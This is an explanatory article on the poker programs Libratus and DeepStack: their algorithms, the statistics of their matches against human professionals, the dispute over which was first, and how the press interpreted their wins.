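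| Anna's bet | Share of her bets that are bluffs | How often Ben calls | Anna's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 91% | 54.5 |
| 100 | 33% | 50% | 75 |
| 2,000 | 49% | 5% | 97.6 |

With the largest bet, Anna wins almost the whole pot on average, although half her hands are worthless. Ben should rarely call, and when he does, he is slightly more likely to lose than to win. This works because Ben's hand always beats her worthless hands and loses to her strong ones. In a real game, he might have the best possible hand himself, and Anna could then lose a bet of 20 times the pot. The right size therefore depends on which hands each player could have at that point, and a program that calculates this will sometimes choose a size that looks absurd.

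Libratus's use of many bet sizes is hard for people to copy. Each size needs its own mixture of good hands and bluffs, since an opponent could fold to a size that always meant a good hand. In a comment quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*, Kim estimated that Libratus mixed 10 or 15 sizes, and he thought that doing this correctly would be "way too complicated for a human".

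### The self-improver

The players kept finding apparent weaknesses that later disappeared. "We attacked them and attacked them, and now they're gone," Les told New Equipment Digest. This was partly because Libratus's self-improver added new bet sizes to the blueprint during the match.

1. Each day, Libratus recorded the bet sizes that the four players used in the first betting round.
2. It looked at how often they had used each size, and how far that size was from the nearest one in the abstraction. A common raise that fell midway between two known sizes mattered more than an equally common one that almost matched a known size.
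3. It chose three sizes to work on. The developers settled on three because the supercomputer could usually solve that many reasonably accurately in 24 hours.
4. Overnight, it computed an equilibrium strategy for everything that could follow each of these bets.
5. In the morning, it added the answers that had converged well enough to the blueprint. From then on, Libratus had a proper response to that bet and no longer needed to round it.

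The match had 19 nights between days of play, so the self-improver added at most 57 bet sizes. Each addition would work against any opponent who used that size.

The fourth step had two versions. In the safer one, the simulated opponent could choose between the new size and a default size. The riskier version left out the default size, and Libratus used its answers only if the opponent chose the new size most of the time. Including the default size matters because the right response to a raise depends on which hands the opponent makes it with. If the simulated opponent can raise only to 275 chips, it will do so with every hand worth raising, whereas a real player might raise to 275 with the best hands and to 300 with the others.

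The self-improver combined the bets of all four players and used only their sizes. It kept no record of who folded or called too much. Many people nevertheless thought that Libratus had learned each player's habits, a theory Sandholm rejected. Some of the players suspected that it played differently against each of them, and McAulay told Aupperlee that Libratus stopped bluffing when a player started calling every bet.

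Sandholm's group had methods for modelling opponents, but he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had decided not to use them. A program that departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent's mistakes can be exploited in turn, and he thought these players had few weaknesses and were experts at exploiting opponents who tried this. Brown and Sandholm concede, however, that the riskier version of the fourth step could be seen as exploitative.

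McAulay's impression is still understandable. Libratus chose at random between bluffing and checking, so any player would sometimes see a long run of hands without a bluff. He said that without statistics "you don't know if you're being paranoid or not".

Sandholm said at the time that the program analysed which holes the players had "identified and exploited". The published method is simpler. It considers how often the players used a bet size, not whether they made money with it, so a size could get a new answer even if it had been losing them chips. The players' plan practically guaranteed that they would use some sizes a lot. Les had told Motherboard before the match that they needed to find any weakness and exploit it as hard as possible. McAulay said afterwards that if they had known how good Libratus was, "we wouldn't have made it as obvious as to what we were doing".

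Nobody knows how much the self-improver contributed to the win. Brown and Sandholm's 2018 paper doesn't compare Libratus with a version that lacked it. The self-improver worked only on the first betting round, so it can't have fixed any weakness the players found in how Libratus played the flop, turn or river.

### How much luck could explain

Libratus won 1,766,250 chips over 120,000 hands, an average of 14.72 chips a hand, or 147 mbb/hand with a big blind of 100. Brown and Sandholm give a P value of 0.0002, which means that two equally good sides would finish this far apart about once in 5,000 matches.

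Their paper doesn't give the standard error, but it can be calculated from the P value. A two-sided P value of 0.0002 puts the result 3.72 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 147/3.72, or about 40 mbb/hand. (If the P value is one-sided, the standard error is about 42.) Multiplying 40 by the square root of 120,000 gives a standard deviation of roughly 13,900 mbb for a single hand, or almost 14 big blinds.

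The same figure can be used to check the 2015 result. Over 80,000 hands, the standard error would be 13,900/√80,000, or about 49 mbb/hand, which puts the humans' lead of 92 mbb/hand at 1.87 standard errors. That is significant at the 90% level, which requires 1.645, but not at the 95% level, which requires 1.96, as Ganzfried reported. Neither he nor Brown and Sandholm made this calculation, and it assumes that hands varied as much in one match as in the other. On these numbers, the humans would have needed about 35,000 more chips, less than two full stacks, to reach the 95% level in 2015.

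Polk called the 2017 result "an absolute beatdown" and said that the humans had lost about 2.5 times as fast as Claudico had. The true ratio is 1.6. His figure is close to the ratio of total chips lost, which does not account for the greater number of hands in the second match. The two results are still 239 mbb/hand apart, nearly four standard errors, so the improvement from Claudico to Libratus is far too large to be luck.

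Libratus also finished ahead of each player individually.

| Player | Result in chips | Result in mbb/hand | Prize by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong Kim | −85,649 | −29 | $74,348 |
| Daniel McAulay | −277,657 | −93 | $61,213 |
| Jimmy Chou | −522,857 | −174 | $44,439 |
| Jason Les | −880,087 | −293 | $20,000 |
| Total | −1,766,250 | −147 | $200,000 |

Each player's result covers only 30,000 hands, so it has a standard error of about 80 mbb/hand. Kim's loss is therefore indistinguishable from breaking even. The order of the four players is also weak evidence of their relative skill. Even if they had all been equally good, the gap between the best and worst results would typically have been about 165 mbb/hand by luck alone, compared with 265 in the match.

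The players' recovery in the first week could easily have been luck too. They gained about 110,000 chips over roughly 10,000 hands, and a typical swing over that many hands is 140,000. It's harder to say whether Libratus improved during the match, as Les and Chou believed. It won about 15 mbb/hand in the first six days and 197 after that, a difference of two standard errors. But day six was the players' best moment, so splitting the match there exaggerates the change. Some of the change may also have come from the players getting worse.

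### Was it a fair test?

The players were tired. McAulay said they sometimes played for 12 hours a day, then had a quick dinner, studied the day's hands and slept for a couple of hours. By the end of day 9 they were almost 5,000 hands behind schedule, so they had to play about 1,600 a day each from then on. Michael Bowling of the Alberta group doubted that people could be at their best after nearly a month of this.

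Fatigue probably made the margin larger but is unlikely to explain the whole defeat. The 2015 team played about as many hands a day, though for a week less, and beat Claudico. Without the final day, when the players were rushing, Libratus would still have won by about 136 mbb/hand, more than three standard errors above zero.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) describes a later match in which Kim played a different program, ReBeL, in much better conditions. He played 7,500 hands from home, whenever he liked and at his own pace, and earned about a dollar a hand, or more if he did well. After a correction for luck, he lost by 165 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 69. Rest and comfort weren't enough for him to beat a program of that kind, though the match doesn't show how he would have done against Libratus if he had been rested.

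The players also lacked the displays they use online, which show statistics such as how often an opponent folds or raises. McAulay said this cost them "a lot of money", because they couldn't tell during play whether Libratus had changed. The complaint seems reasonable, though the nightly records showed them every hand Libratus had folded or bluffed with, which no display could have done.

The prize money was a weaker incentive than it looks. Under the prize formula, winning one more big blind at the end would have earned Kim about $3.70. In a 2015 challenge match against another specialist, Nick Frame, he had played with a real-money big blind of $50. The formula didn't give whoever was last a reason to try hard, though Sandholm said it gave players one however far behind they were. Les finished 357,000 chips behind Chou, and would have received $20,000 whether he lost 600,000 chips or two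 million. However, the humans won their 2015 match against an AI under the same kind of formula, with half as much money.

A more technical objection is that the P value treats all the hands as independent, although both sides changed their strategies during the match. (Brown and Sandholm write that this makes the assumption "not entirely inappropriate", apparently a slip for "appropriate".) The objection is weaker than it might seem because every deal was random. Changes in strategy affected how much each side could expect to win, but a lucky hand didn't make the next one luckier. The 147 mbb/hand is best understood as Libratus's average edge while both sides kept changing their strategies. Mirrored cards do link the hands, but in a way that should cancel some of the luck. The standard error would have to be 75 instead of 40 for the result to lose significance at the 95% level.

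Libratus was repaired every night, so the players never faced a fixed opponent. The supercomputing centre also assigned more machines to it after the match began, according to Spice and Allen. But the players adapted too, sharing what they found and studying Libratus's actual cards every night, while Libratus used only the sizes of their bets. It would be unfair to let only one side revise its strategy. Still, the result measures Libratus together with its overnight computing, and the first day's version might have done worse over 120,000 hands.

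It's also unclear whether these were the best four players available. Sandholm called them four of the top ten specialists, but of the top three in Polk's 2015 ranking, only Kim played in 2017. Polk and Li had together won 742,704 chips from Claudico, while Kim and Les had together lost about 10,000. Luck may explain part of that gap, because Polk was paired with Les and Li with Kim, so good cards for one partner meant bad cards for the other.

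Still, leading specialists have beaten each other by margins like Libratus's. Ganzfried notes that Kim beat Frame by 139 mbb/hand and that Polk beat another professional, Ben Sulsky, by 247, in matches of 15,000 hands each. Luck could account for much of the margin in matches that short, but the results make it conceivable that someone clearly better than these four could have played evenly with Libratus. Kim was the highest-ranked player to face it, and his 30,000 hands were too few to show whether he or Libratus was better.

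## DeepStack and the question of who was first

On 6 January 2017, five days before the Pittsburgh match began, a rival group announced that its program, DeepStack, had already beaten professionals at HUNL. The paper *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) called the program the first to do so. The researchers worked at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague. Their leader was Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved limit hold'em two years earlier.

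DeepStack and Libratus both tried to approximate an equilibrium, and both computed strategies during play. But DeepStack had no blueprint. It computed a new strategy for every decision, starting with the first one in a hand, and discarded that strategy after one action.

### Continual re-solving

A program that discards its strategy still has to play consistently with what it did earlier in the hand. DeepStack did this with a method called continual re-solving, in which it kept two lists. The first was its range, or how likely it was to hold each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, given its actions so far. The second was the amount the opponent could expect to win with each pair they might hold.

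1. At the start of a hand, DeepStack gave every pair in its range the same probability. It took the opponent's values from a calculation for the start of the game.
2. When it had to act, it solved the game from that point on. As in Resolving, the opponent could opt out with any pair and take the listed value, so DeepStack looked for a strategy that gave the opponent no more than those values.
3. After acting, it updated its range by Bayes' rule and replaced the opponent's values with new ones from the same calculation.
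4. When a public card came, it removed the pairs that the card made impossible and switched to the values it had calculated for that card.
5. When the opponent acted, it changed nothing.

In Anna's game, for instance, her range goes from half winners to two thirds winners once she bets.

DeepStack didn't have to change its lists after an opponent's bet because the listed values already assumed that the opponent would choose their best option. It would have listed the pair of kings in the earlier example at about 430 chips, the most that kings could earn with a familiar bet size, so it wouldn't have needed a new value after a bet of 150. It then solved the game from the actual bet and pot, without rounding.

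### Estimating values at a depth limit

Solving from the first decision of a hand would mean solving the whole game, so before the turn DeepStack searched only to the end of the betting round and used a neural network to estimate what each hand would be worth after that. It also searched only a few bet sizes. These two limits left about ten million decision points, which it could solve in under five seconds.

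Chess programs have long searched to a limited depth and then estimated the value of the position. In poker, though, a hand's value depends on what both players might hold. Ben's hand is worth 25 chips to him when Anna is equally likely to have a winner or a loser. If she has a winner two thirds of the time, the same hand is worth nothing. DeepStack's network therefore took both players' ranges, the pot size and the public cards as input, and estimated the value of every hand each player might hold. The ranges changed with each iteration of the solver, so DeepStack had to run the network again each time.

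The group trained its networks on random situations, without records of human play. They first solved ten million situations from the turn, which took over 175 core years, or about 1.5 million core hours, and trained a network on the solutions. They then used that network to help solve a million situations from the flop, and trained a second network on those. The blueprint for Libratus took 3 million core hours.

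Moravčík and colleagues proved that the exploitability of this method is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the error in the network's values, T is the number of solver iterations, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Better estimates and more computing therefore bring the strategy as close to equilibrium as desired. But they acknowledge that the theorem no longer holds once the program considers only a few bet sizes. According to *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, the program also took a shortcut when it was first to act in a new round. In 90% of cases, its solver assumed that the opponent held a hand from an estimated range and couldn't opt out. This resembles the unsafe solving that Libratus used on reaching the turn, and it gives up the guarantee if the estimate is wrong. Both programs had a theorem behind them, and neither played exactly the method in its theorem.

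### The two programs compared

| | Libratus | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-flop and flop | Normally follows the blueprint | Solves to the end of the round, then uses the network |
| Turn | Solves to the end of the hand, with every hand separate | Solves to the end of the hand, but groups hands on the river |
| River | Solves to the end of the hand | Solves to the end of the hand |
| When it solves | On reaching the turn, and after each later bet or raise by the opponent | Whenever it acts, though it reuses stored results before the flop |
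| Off-tree bets before the turn | Rounds them, unless the self-improver has added that size | Solves from the actual bet |
| Off-tree bets from the turn on | Solves from the actual bet | Solves from the actual bet |
| Its own bets | A tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot | Half the pot, the pot or all-in, plus twice the pot on the river |
| Hardware for each game | 50 supercomputer machines | One graphics card |

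DeepStack took three seconds per action on average, while its human opponents took 15. (Some of them were playing several games at once.)

DeepStack's clearest advantage was on the first two betting rounds, where Libratus still had to round an opponent's bets to sizes in its blueprint. But Libratus's blueprint had exact card information for those rounds, while DeepStack relied on network estimates of everything after them. Brown and Sandholm list two further features of Libratus that DeepStack lacked, counting an opponent's earlier mistakes as gifts and varying its own bet sizes from hand to hand. Both groups agree that DeepStack's continual re-solving and Libratus's nested subgame solving were developed independently.

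Having no blueprint also made DeepStack more flexible. It could play "freezeout" matches, in which players keep their chips from one hand to the next until one has none left. A blueprint for 20,000-chip stacks would be little use in these matches. DeepStack won 14 of the 28 it played against people.

### The study

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit the opponents through its national member organisations. The group accepted only people who described themselves as professional poker players when they registered. Thirty-three players from 17 countries took part between 7 November and 12 December 2016. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands online and could play up to four games at once. The top three among those who finished received 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

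Only 11 of the 33 players finished, one of them after the deadline. The full group played 44,852 hands, and DeepStack won 492 mbb/hand, with a 95% margin of error of 220. After a correction for luck, the figure was 486 ± 40.

DeepStack's win rate was more than three times Libratus's 147 mbb/hand, but its opponents were very uneven. The 11 finishers lost 394 mbb/hand on average. From the published results, the other 22 lost about 742, almost exactly what they would have lost by folding every hand. Two of the finishers lost about 1,000. These players were either poor at the two-player game or not trying very hard. Only the top three won prizes, so the others had little reason to try once they had fallen behind.

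The six most successful finishers lost an average of 154 mbb/hand to DeepStack, about as much as the four specialists lost to Libratus. (One of the six was Phil Laak, who had played Polaris in 2007.) This comparison is unfair to DeepStack because it leaves out the players who lost most heavily, but it shows how much the overall figure depended on weak opponents.

### Taking the luck out

Luck would normally make 3,000 hands far too few to judge a player. Martin Sturc, who did best of the 11 players who finished, won 515 ± 575 mbb/hand from DeepStack in actual chips, but his result corrected for luck was a loss of 70 ± 119. Three of the 11 finished ahead in chips, but on the corrected figures all 11 lost, ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

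The correction is the work of Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *AIVAT*, and its name stands for action-informed value assessment tool. It makes three adjustments to each hand:

- It averages the result over all the private cards the program could have held, given how it played. Johanson had done something similar for Polaris.
- It subtracts the luck of the public cards. If the river card raises the estimated value of the program's position from 200 chips to 500, AIVAT takes 300 off the result.
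- It subtracts the luck in the program's own random choices, such as whether it happened to bluff.

In Anna's game, her position is worth 75 chips before she acts, provided she and Ben both play their equilibrium strategies. If she bets, two thirds of her possible hands are winners, and her position is worth 100. If she checks, she must have a losing hand, and her position is worth nothing. AIVAT therefore subtracts 25 from her result when she bets and adds 75 when she checks.

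| What happens | Anna's actual winnings | Average over her possible hands | Correction | AIVAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She checks | 0 | 0 | +75 | 75 |
| She bets, Ben folds | 100 | 100 | −25 | 75 |
| She bets, Ben calls | 200 or −100 | 100 | −25 | 75 |

Her actual winnings range from −100 to 200, but the score is always 75, so one hand is enough to show what her strategy earns.

Bad estimates leave more noise in the results but don't favour either side. Suppose AIVAT wrongly values a bet at 120 instead of 100. It then values her position before she acts at 3/4 × 120 = 90, because she bets three quarters of the time. The corrections become −30 and +90, and the scores become 70 when she bets and 90 when she checks, which still average 75.

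In a real match some noise remains, partly because AIVAT can't correct for the opponent's choices without knowing the opponent's strategy. DeepStack's own value estimates nevertheless cut the standard deviation by 85%, which Burch and colleagues equate to needing 44 times fewer hands. (The published margins of 220 and 40 imply a slightly smaller gain, of about 30 times.)

The mirrored cards in Pittsburgh removed much less luck than AIVAT did. Judging by the remaining noise in DeepStack's results, a match scored with AIVAT would need only about 12,000 hands to be as precise as the 120,000-hand Libratus match, assuming the hands varied as much in both. But AIVAT can't correct for weak or careless opponents, so DeepStack's result, though precise, was not a test against the best players.

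### Hard to exploit, but how strong?

The group also tested DeepStack against local best response, the simple adversary that had won more than 3,000 mbb/hand from each of four earlier programs. Local best response lost at least 383 mbb/hand to DeepStack in every setting, including one where it tried 56 bet sizes on the flop, the round in which DeepStack relied most on its network.

This is good evidence that DeepStack had avoided the worst weaknesses of earlier programs. It doesn't show that DeepStack was close to an equilibrium, since a cleverer adversary might have found other flaws. It also doesn't show how well DeepStack would have done against another program.

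In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) tried to find out by building a copy of DeepStack. The copy did slightly better than the original against the adversary when the adversary could only fold or call. But it lost to Slumbot, a program with a precomputed strategy, by 63 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands. The adversary had heavily beaten an earlier version of Slumbot, so the two tests ranked the programs in opposite orders.

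The loss should be read with caution because it wasn't statistically significant (the standard error was 40 mbb/hand), a copy may differ from the original in ways that matter, and one of the four authors, Noam Brown, had built Libratus. Still, a clearly superior program should have won. The weakness seems to have been in the execution rather than the idea, because Zarick and colleagues' improved version, Supremus, used the same basic method with a faster solver, more bet sizes and much more training data, and it beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/hand with a standard error of 44.

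### Who was first?

DeepStack's study ended a month before Libratus's match began. Science published the DeepStack paper in March and the Libratus paper in December. Card Player's *Another Poker AI Beats Humans At No-Limit Hold'em* nevertheless called DeepStack the "second" machine to beat skilled players at the game, while noting that DeepStack's match had begun the year before.

The disagreement is about what counted as winning. The January version of the DeepStack paper called it the "first computer program to beat professional poker players" at HUNL. The abstract in Science dropped "first", but Murray and Pascoe kept it in *Media Release*, an announcement from Alberta's AI institute. Carnegie Mellon University called its win the first against the "best human players", and Brown and Sandholm described Libratus as the "first - and so far only - AI to defeat top human professionals" in the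 game.

One of Brown and Sandholm's two objections to DeepStack was that its opponents, though professionals, weren't specialists in the two-player game. Bowling conceded to New Equipment Digest that Libratus had faced better players, though he thought the long match might have worn them down. Even if it did, that wouldn't make DeepStack's opponents any stronger. They had easier conditions, since they played from their own computers and needed to play only 3,000 hands in four weeks, but they also had much weaker incentives, and many of them played badly.

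The other objection was that nobody had shown DeepStack beating an earlier program. Sandholm and Brown said that Baby Tartanian8 had been available for testing during the DeepStack study, and that the Alberta group refused a match against it in December 2017. They concluded that there was "no indication of [DeepStack] being even the second-best AI for the game".

The Alberta group had preferred to test DeepStack with local best response, because matches between programs are a poor measure of exploitability. But a match would still have shown which program won more chips, and the later result against Slumbot suggests that DeepStack might well have lost. The Carnegie Mellon pair didn't offer a match against Libratus itself, which they said would take too much computing and serve no purpose, and the two programs never played each other.

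DeepStack was the first program to beat professional poker players at HUNL by a statistically significant margin, and the first to do so in a published scientific paper. Libratus was the first to beat leading specialists in the game. Schmid, one of DeepStack's two lead authors, later wrote in his thesis that DeepStack was the first to beat "professional human players" and that Libratus beat "top human professional players" shortly afterwards.

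## How researchers, players and the press read the result

### What people had expected

When Sandholm began working on poker 12 years before the match, he thought no computer would beat the best players, "at least not in my lifetime", as Eadicicco (2017) reported in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*. Adam Kucharski, who wrote a book on the mathematics of gambling, told New Equipment Digest that no-limit hold'em was known as "more of an art than a science", and that people had expected it to stay safe from machines for much longer. Software Engineering Daily's *Poker Artificial Intelligence with Noam Brown* (2017) described the belief that poker was "too human to be automated". A 2012 web comic ranked games by how close computers were to dominating them, and put poker and Go among those that top humans still won. According to Quartz, when a viewer of the match's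 livestream reminded Brown of the comic on the last day, he laughed and said its rankings needed to move up.

The betting odds of 4 or 5 to 1 against Libratus implied a 17% to 20% chance of winning. Sandholm said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that betting sites were still offering even odds after the professionals had lost three days in a row. He thought that people had too much confidence in other people, and that they found it hard to believe a machine was better until they had seen it.

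The bettors responded fairly sensibly to noisy evidence when they raised their estimate of Libratus's chances from one in five to one in two. The last program to try had lost by 92 mbb/hand. Three days at the planned pace came to 18,000 hands, over which luck alone would typically move the average by about 100 mbb/hand.

Not everyone in the field was surprised, since Bowling had correctly guessed the timing in 2015. Brown told The Christian Science Monitor that everyone expected computers to win eventually, but "nobody expected this, not even us", referring to how soon they won and by how much.

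### "Surpassed" at what?

In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, Sandholm said that the best AI had surpassed the best humans at "strategic reasoning with imperfect information". This was the most ambitious claim about the result from anyone who knew how the program worked, and he repeated it in interviews for months.

Game theorists use "strategic reasoning" to mean choosing well when the best choice depends on the choices of other people, who are reasoning about you too. Libratus plainly did this, and did it better than four specialists. In ordinary speech, the phrase also covers working out who the other players are, what they want and what they could do, as a general or a negotiator must before looking for the best plan. The rules gave Libratus all of this at the start, including the number of players, the deck, the legal bets and the exact payoff of every outcome. None of these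 changed during the match, so the remaining task was an enormous calculation.

Sandholm usually made formalization a condition, telling Communications of the ACM that the methods suited "any multi-agent setting that can be formalized". The same article credits him with the view that AI can outplay a human's best efforts in any game, which goes far beyond the evidence. He had told Eadicicco that AI was worse than people at many games because nobody had studied them yet.

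It was also unclear how well the methods would carry over to games that did fit the description. Brown told the Monitor that "none of the algorithms in Libratus are specific to poker". That is true of the core algorithms, and it distinguishes Libratus from a program full of hand-written poker advice. But in their public question-and-answer session, Sandholm and Brown said the code had many poker-specific details, which made it run "orders of magnitude faster". Another game would need its own shortcuts or a much bigger computer. In 2017 nobody had used the program's methods to beat the best humans at anything else.

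### Bluffing and deception

"The computer can't win at poker if it can't bluff," said Frank Pfenning, the head of Carnegie Mellon's computer science department. Reporters emphasized bluffing. New Equipment Digest wrote that games like poker require a human sort of intelligence, including the ability to deceive an opponent and to sense when the opponent is deceiving you. Nautilus's *Computers Beat Humans at Poker. Next Up* described how Libratus sometimes reraised with a weak hand, and concluded that the program had "figured out it could outdo a bluff with a bigger bluff". Sandholm said that if his ten-year-old daughter had made that move, he would have taught her not to.

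He also told Eadicicco that bluffing was "not really programmed in". The algorithm receives the rules and produces a strategy that includes bluffs. In Anna's game, bluffing with half her losing hands gives her the best guaranteed result, so nobody has to tell her to bluff. The strange re-raises probably have a similar explanation. If Libratus had re-raised only with strong hands, its opponents could have folded to every re-raise without losing anything by it.

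Whether this counts as deception depends on what the word means. Before Anna acts, Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that she has the winning hand. When she bets, he should raise that to two thirds. If she is bluffing, her bet has moved him further from the truth, so a single bluff does mislead him. But she has the winning hand for two thirds of her bets, so his belief is correct on average. Anna could even show him her whole strategy beforehand and still average 75 chips a hand, whereas a swindle works only while the victim is wrong about what is going on.

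Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, came much closer to describing how Libratus worked. InsideHook's *The Amazing Accomplishment of AI Mastering Poker* quotes him as saying that poker has "no single optimal move" and that an AI player has to randomise to keep opponents unsure when it is bluffing.

Libratus did reason about another mind in a limited sense. Sandholm explained on the podcast that a player with a bad hand is better off if the opponent believes it is good, so the value of a hand depends on both players' beliefs. Game-solving methods account for this by calculating those beliefs with Bayes' rule. But they are the beliefs of an ideal opponent who makes no mistakes, so they would have been the same for Dong Kim and Jason Les, and would not have changed on the day when Kim was too upset to play well.

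*Poker is about to be tackled by AI* (2017), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, called poker far more complicated than Go, partly because players can bluff, bluff that they are bluffing, and so on without end. This describes well how it feels to play. A human expert tries to stay one step ahead of an opponent who keeps adjusting. Anna doesn't need to do this when she plays her equilibrium strategy, because Ben gains nothing by adjusting to it.

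The Utrecht post also divided poker into calculating chances, adjusting one's strategy to the opponent, and psychological trickery. It suggested that a computer could make up for lacking the third skill by being better at the first two, so one could still deny that it had a poker player's social intelligence. That conclusion is right, but the post overstates the computer's skill at adjusting to opponents. Libratus hardly adjusted to its opponents, apart from adding the bet sizes they used.

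On the podcast, Sandholm said tells are "a huge thing" in a Friday evening game, but that leading players hide them so well that looking for them is hardly worth the effort. He and Brown pointed out that a professional could wear a bag over their head. In Pittsburgh, everyone was looking at a screen, so physical tells didn't matter. Sandholm and Brown worried more that the program might give something away, for instance if the humans discovered that it never bluffed.

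Brown called the program "fearless" in Quartz, which explained that Libratus would always choose a 10% chance of $20,000, worth $2,000 on average, over a guaranteed $1,999. This is indifference to risk rather than courage, and Sandholm and Brown themselves used the plainer term "risk-neutral". Participants in the Physics Forums thread *Libratus, computer poker champion* objected that the stakes are different for people, who have limited money and care about losing it. That is a good reason for caution when gambling one's own savings, but a weaker excuse for the professionals, who had none of their own money at stake.

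### "Like it could see my cards"

About halfway through the match, Kim said he felt as if he were playing someone who was cheating, "like it could see my cards". He added that he wasn't accusing it of anything: "It was just that good." Only the players got to see their opponent's cards, which they could review each night.

An equilibrium strategy could plausibly make professionals feel that their opponent knows when they are bluffing. Most people fold too often or call too often, and professionals make a living by noticing which. But if Ben calls exactly half of Anna's pot-sized bets, her losing hands earn nothing on average whether she bluffs with them or not. A player used to making money from well-timed bluffs would find that they had all stopped working.

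The players were generous in defeat. McAulay told Communications of the ACM that "in the end we really got beat", and Les called the program "a truly monumental achievement in AI". Les also told the Monitor that no human opponent could ever do anything worse to a player than Libratus had, and that playing any human would "seem like a walk in the park".

He may be right about himself, but for a weak player a good human could be considerably worse. Anna's average winnings show the difference.

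| What Ben does | Anna's equilibrium strategy | Anna's best strategy against this Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 75 | 100 (bluff with every losing hand) |
| Calls half the time | 75 | 75 |
| Always calls | 75 | 100 (never bluff) |

In some simple games, an equilibrium strategy wins exactly as much from a hopeless opponent as from a perfect one. In real poker it profits from many mistakes, but it still wins less than a strategy tailored to exploit them could. Darse Billings, who by then worked for an online gaming company, told New Equipment Digest that beating bad players is a completely separate problem from beating elite ones.

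On the podcast, Sandholm described a compromise that Libratus didn't use, in which a program starts from the equilibrium strategy and departs from it only in situations where it has gathered data on the opponent's mistakes.

The equilibrium approach can fail with more than two players. Bowling once had three programs play each other, two as close to perfect as his group could make them and one that raised recklessly. The reckless program lost a little, one of the good programs won a lot, and the other "lost its shirt". In a two-player game, whatever one player loses through a mistake goes to the other, but with three players, one player's mistake can move money between the other two, and a sound strategy doesn't protect against that.

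Eric Hollreiser, a spokesman for Amaya, which owned the largest online poker site, said the Pittsburgh format was "far, far removed from the reality of what happens at tables". Amaya had an obvious interest in saying so, but he had a point. Libratus faced only one opponent at a time, and both started every hand with equal stacks, so it never had to handle pressure from an opponent who began with more chips. Nautilus called it "arguably the best poker player on the planet", though that was arguably true only of one form of poker, against people who were already very good.

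### From the card table to the bargaining table

Halfway through the match, MIT Technology Review's *Why Poker Is a Big Deal for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) explained that hidden information makes poker resemble many real-world situations more closely than other games do. Most commentators agreed, and some went further. Pfenning asked people to imagine a smartphone that could negotiate the best price on a new car. Zhu (2018), in The Gradient's *Libratus: the world's best poker player*, thought humans might soon have company "at the bargaining table". Quartz went furthest, suggesting that we could start relying on "mechanical brains to dictate foreign policy" or to handle hostage negotiations.

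Brown and Sandholm ended their paper in *Science* by predicting that their approach would be "important" for the future growth and application of AI. The university's press release of the same day, *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017), quotes the sentence with "critical" in place of "important". The quotation may come from a different draft.

Pfenning's car is a useful test because its only important similarity to HUNL is hidden information. Suppose a dealer would accept anything above $16,000 and the buyer would pay up to $20,000. A sale makes them $4,000 better off between them, so this isn't a zero-sum game. If both insist on $17,000, or both insist on $19,000, neither can gain by changing alone, so each case is an equilibrium. But if the buyer refuses to go above $17,000 and the dealer refuses to go below $19,000, each is playing an equilibrium strategy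 and there is no sale. This can't happen in HUNL, because any equilibrium strategy is safe against any other. Sandholm made the same general point on the podcast, calling the step from two-player zero-sum games to other games "a big gap, at least in theory".

Quartz's other example was "knowing when a foreign power is bluffing about military strength". Libratus worked out how often a rational opponent would bluff and called often enough to make extra bluffs unprofitable, but it did not detect individual bluffs. Applying the same method to a foreign government would require listing everything both sides could do and putting a number on every outcome, including a war. The confrontation would also happen only once. Libratus's average edge over the professionals was about 1% of the typical swing in a single hand, so it needed tens of thousands of hands before its skill reliably outweighed luck.

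Sandholm also proposed less obvious uses, such as treating infections. He told Engadget about a project in which one should "think of the infection as the opponent". Bacteria evolve without planning ahead, so a treatment designed to withstand a perfect opponent might be needlessly cautious. A doctor would rather exploit the infection's weaknesses, which Libratus did not try to do with its human opponents.

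When a member of the public asked how the program would cope with "unknown unknowns", Sandholm and Brown agreed that the major challenge was to turn real situations into models with defined actions and payoffs. They thought it was possible, but that for some fields it could take ten years and for others 50. This is a much more careful forecast than most of the press gave, and also more careful than Sandholm's remark to Eadicicco ten months earlier that companies now had "a strong reason" to start using this kind of AI. (He had founded companies to sell such methods.)

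The size of the computer was a weaker objection. Nautilus considered Libratus impractical outside research because it ran on a machine with over 7,000 times the processing power of a good laptop. But that figure is for the whole supercomputer, and each game used only 50 of its 846 machines, equivalent to roughly 400 laptops. DeepStack had already played the game well on one graphics card, though perhaps not as well as Libratus.

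By the end of 2018, Sandholm was saying on a podcast that game solving had "just become superhuman" but that there were "almost no applications yet". He still expected automated systems to propose business and military strategies one day, but called this "more of a belief than a substantiated fact".

### After Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Nearly every article presented Libratus as a successor to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Brown and Sandholm won a best paper award at a leading machine learning conference for their work on subgame solving, and Libratus was one of 12 finalists for Science magazine's breakthrough of the year, according to the speaker details for Brown's talk *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*.

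The victory was harder for the public to picture, though, than the defeats of Kasparov and Lee. Both were famous champions, and anyone who knew the rules could watch them lose a game. HUNL has no champion as famous, and Sandholm admitted that people rarely see it on television or in casinos. The evidence that Libratus was better was its average result over 120,000 hands, and Kim won one of the more spectacular of those.

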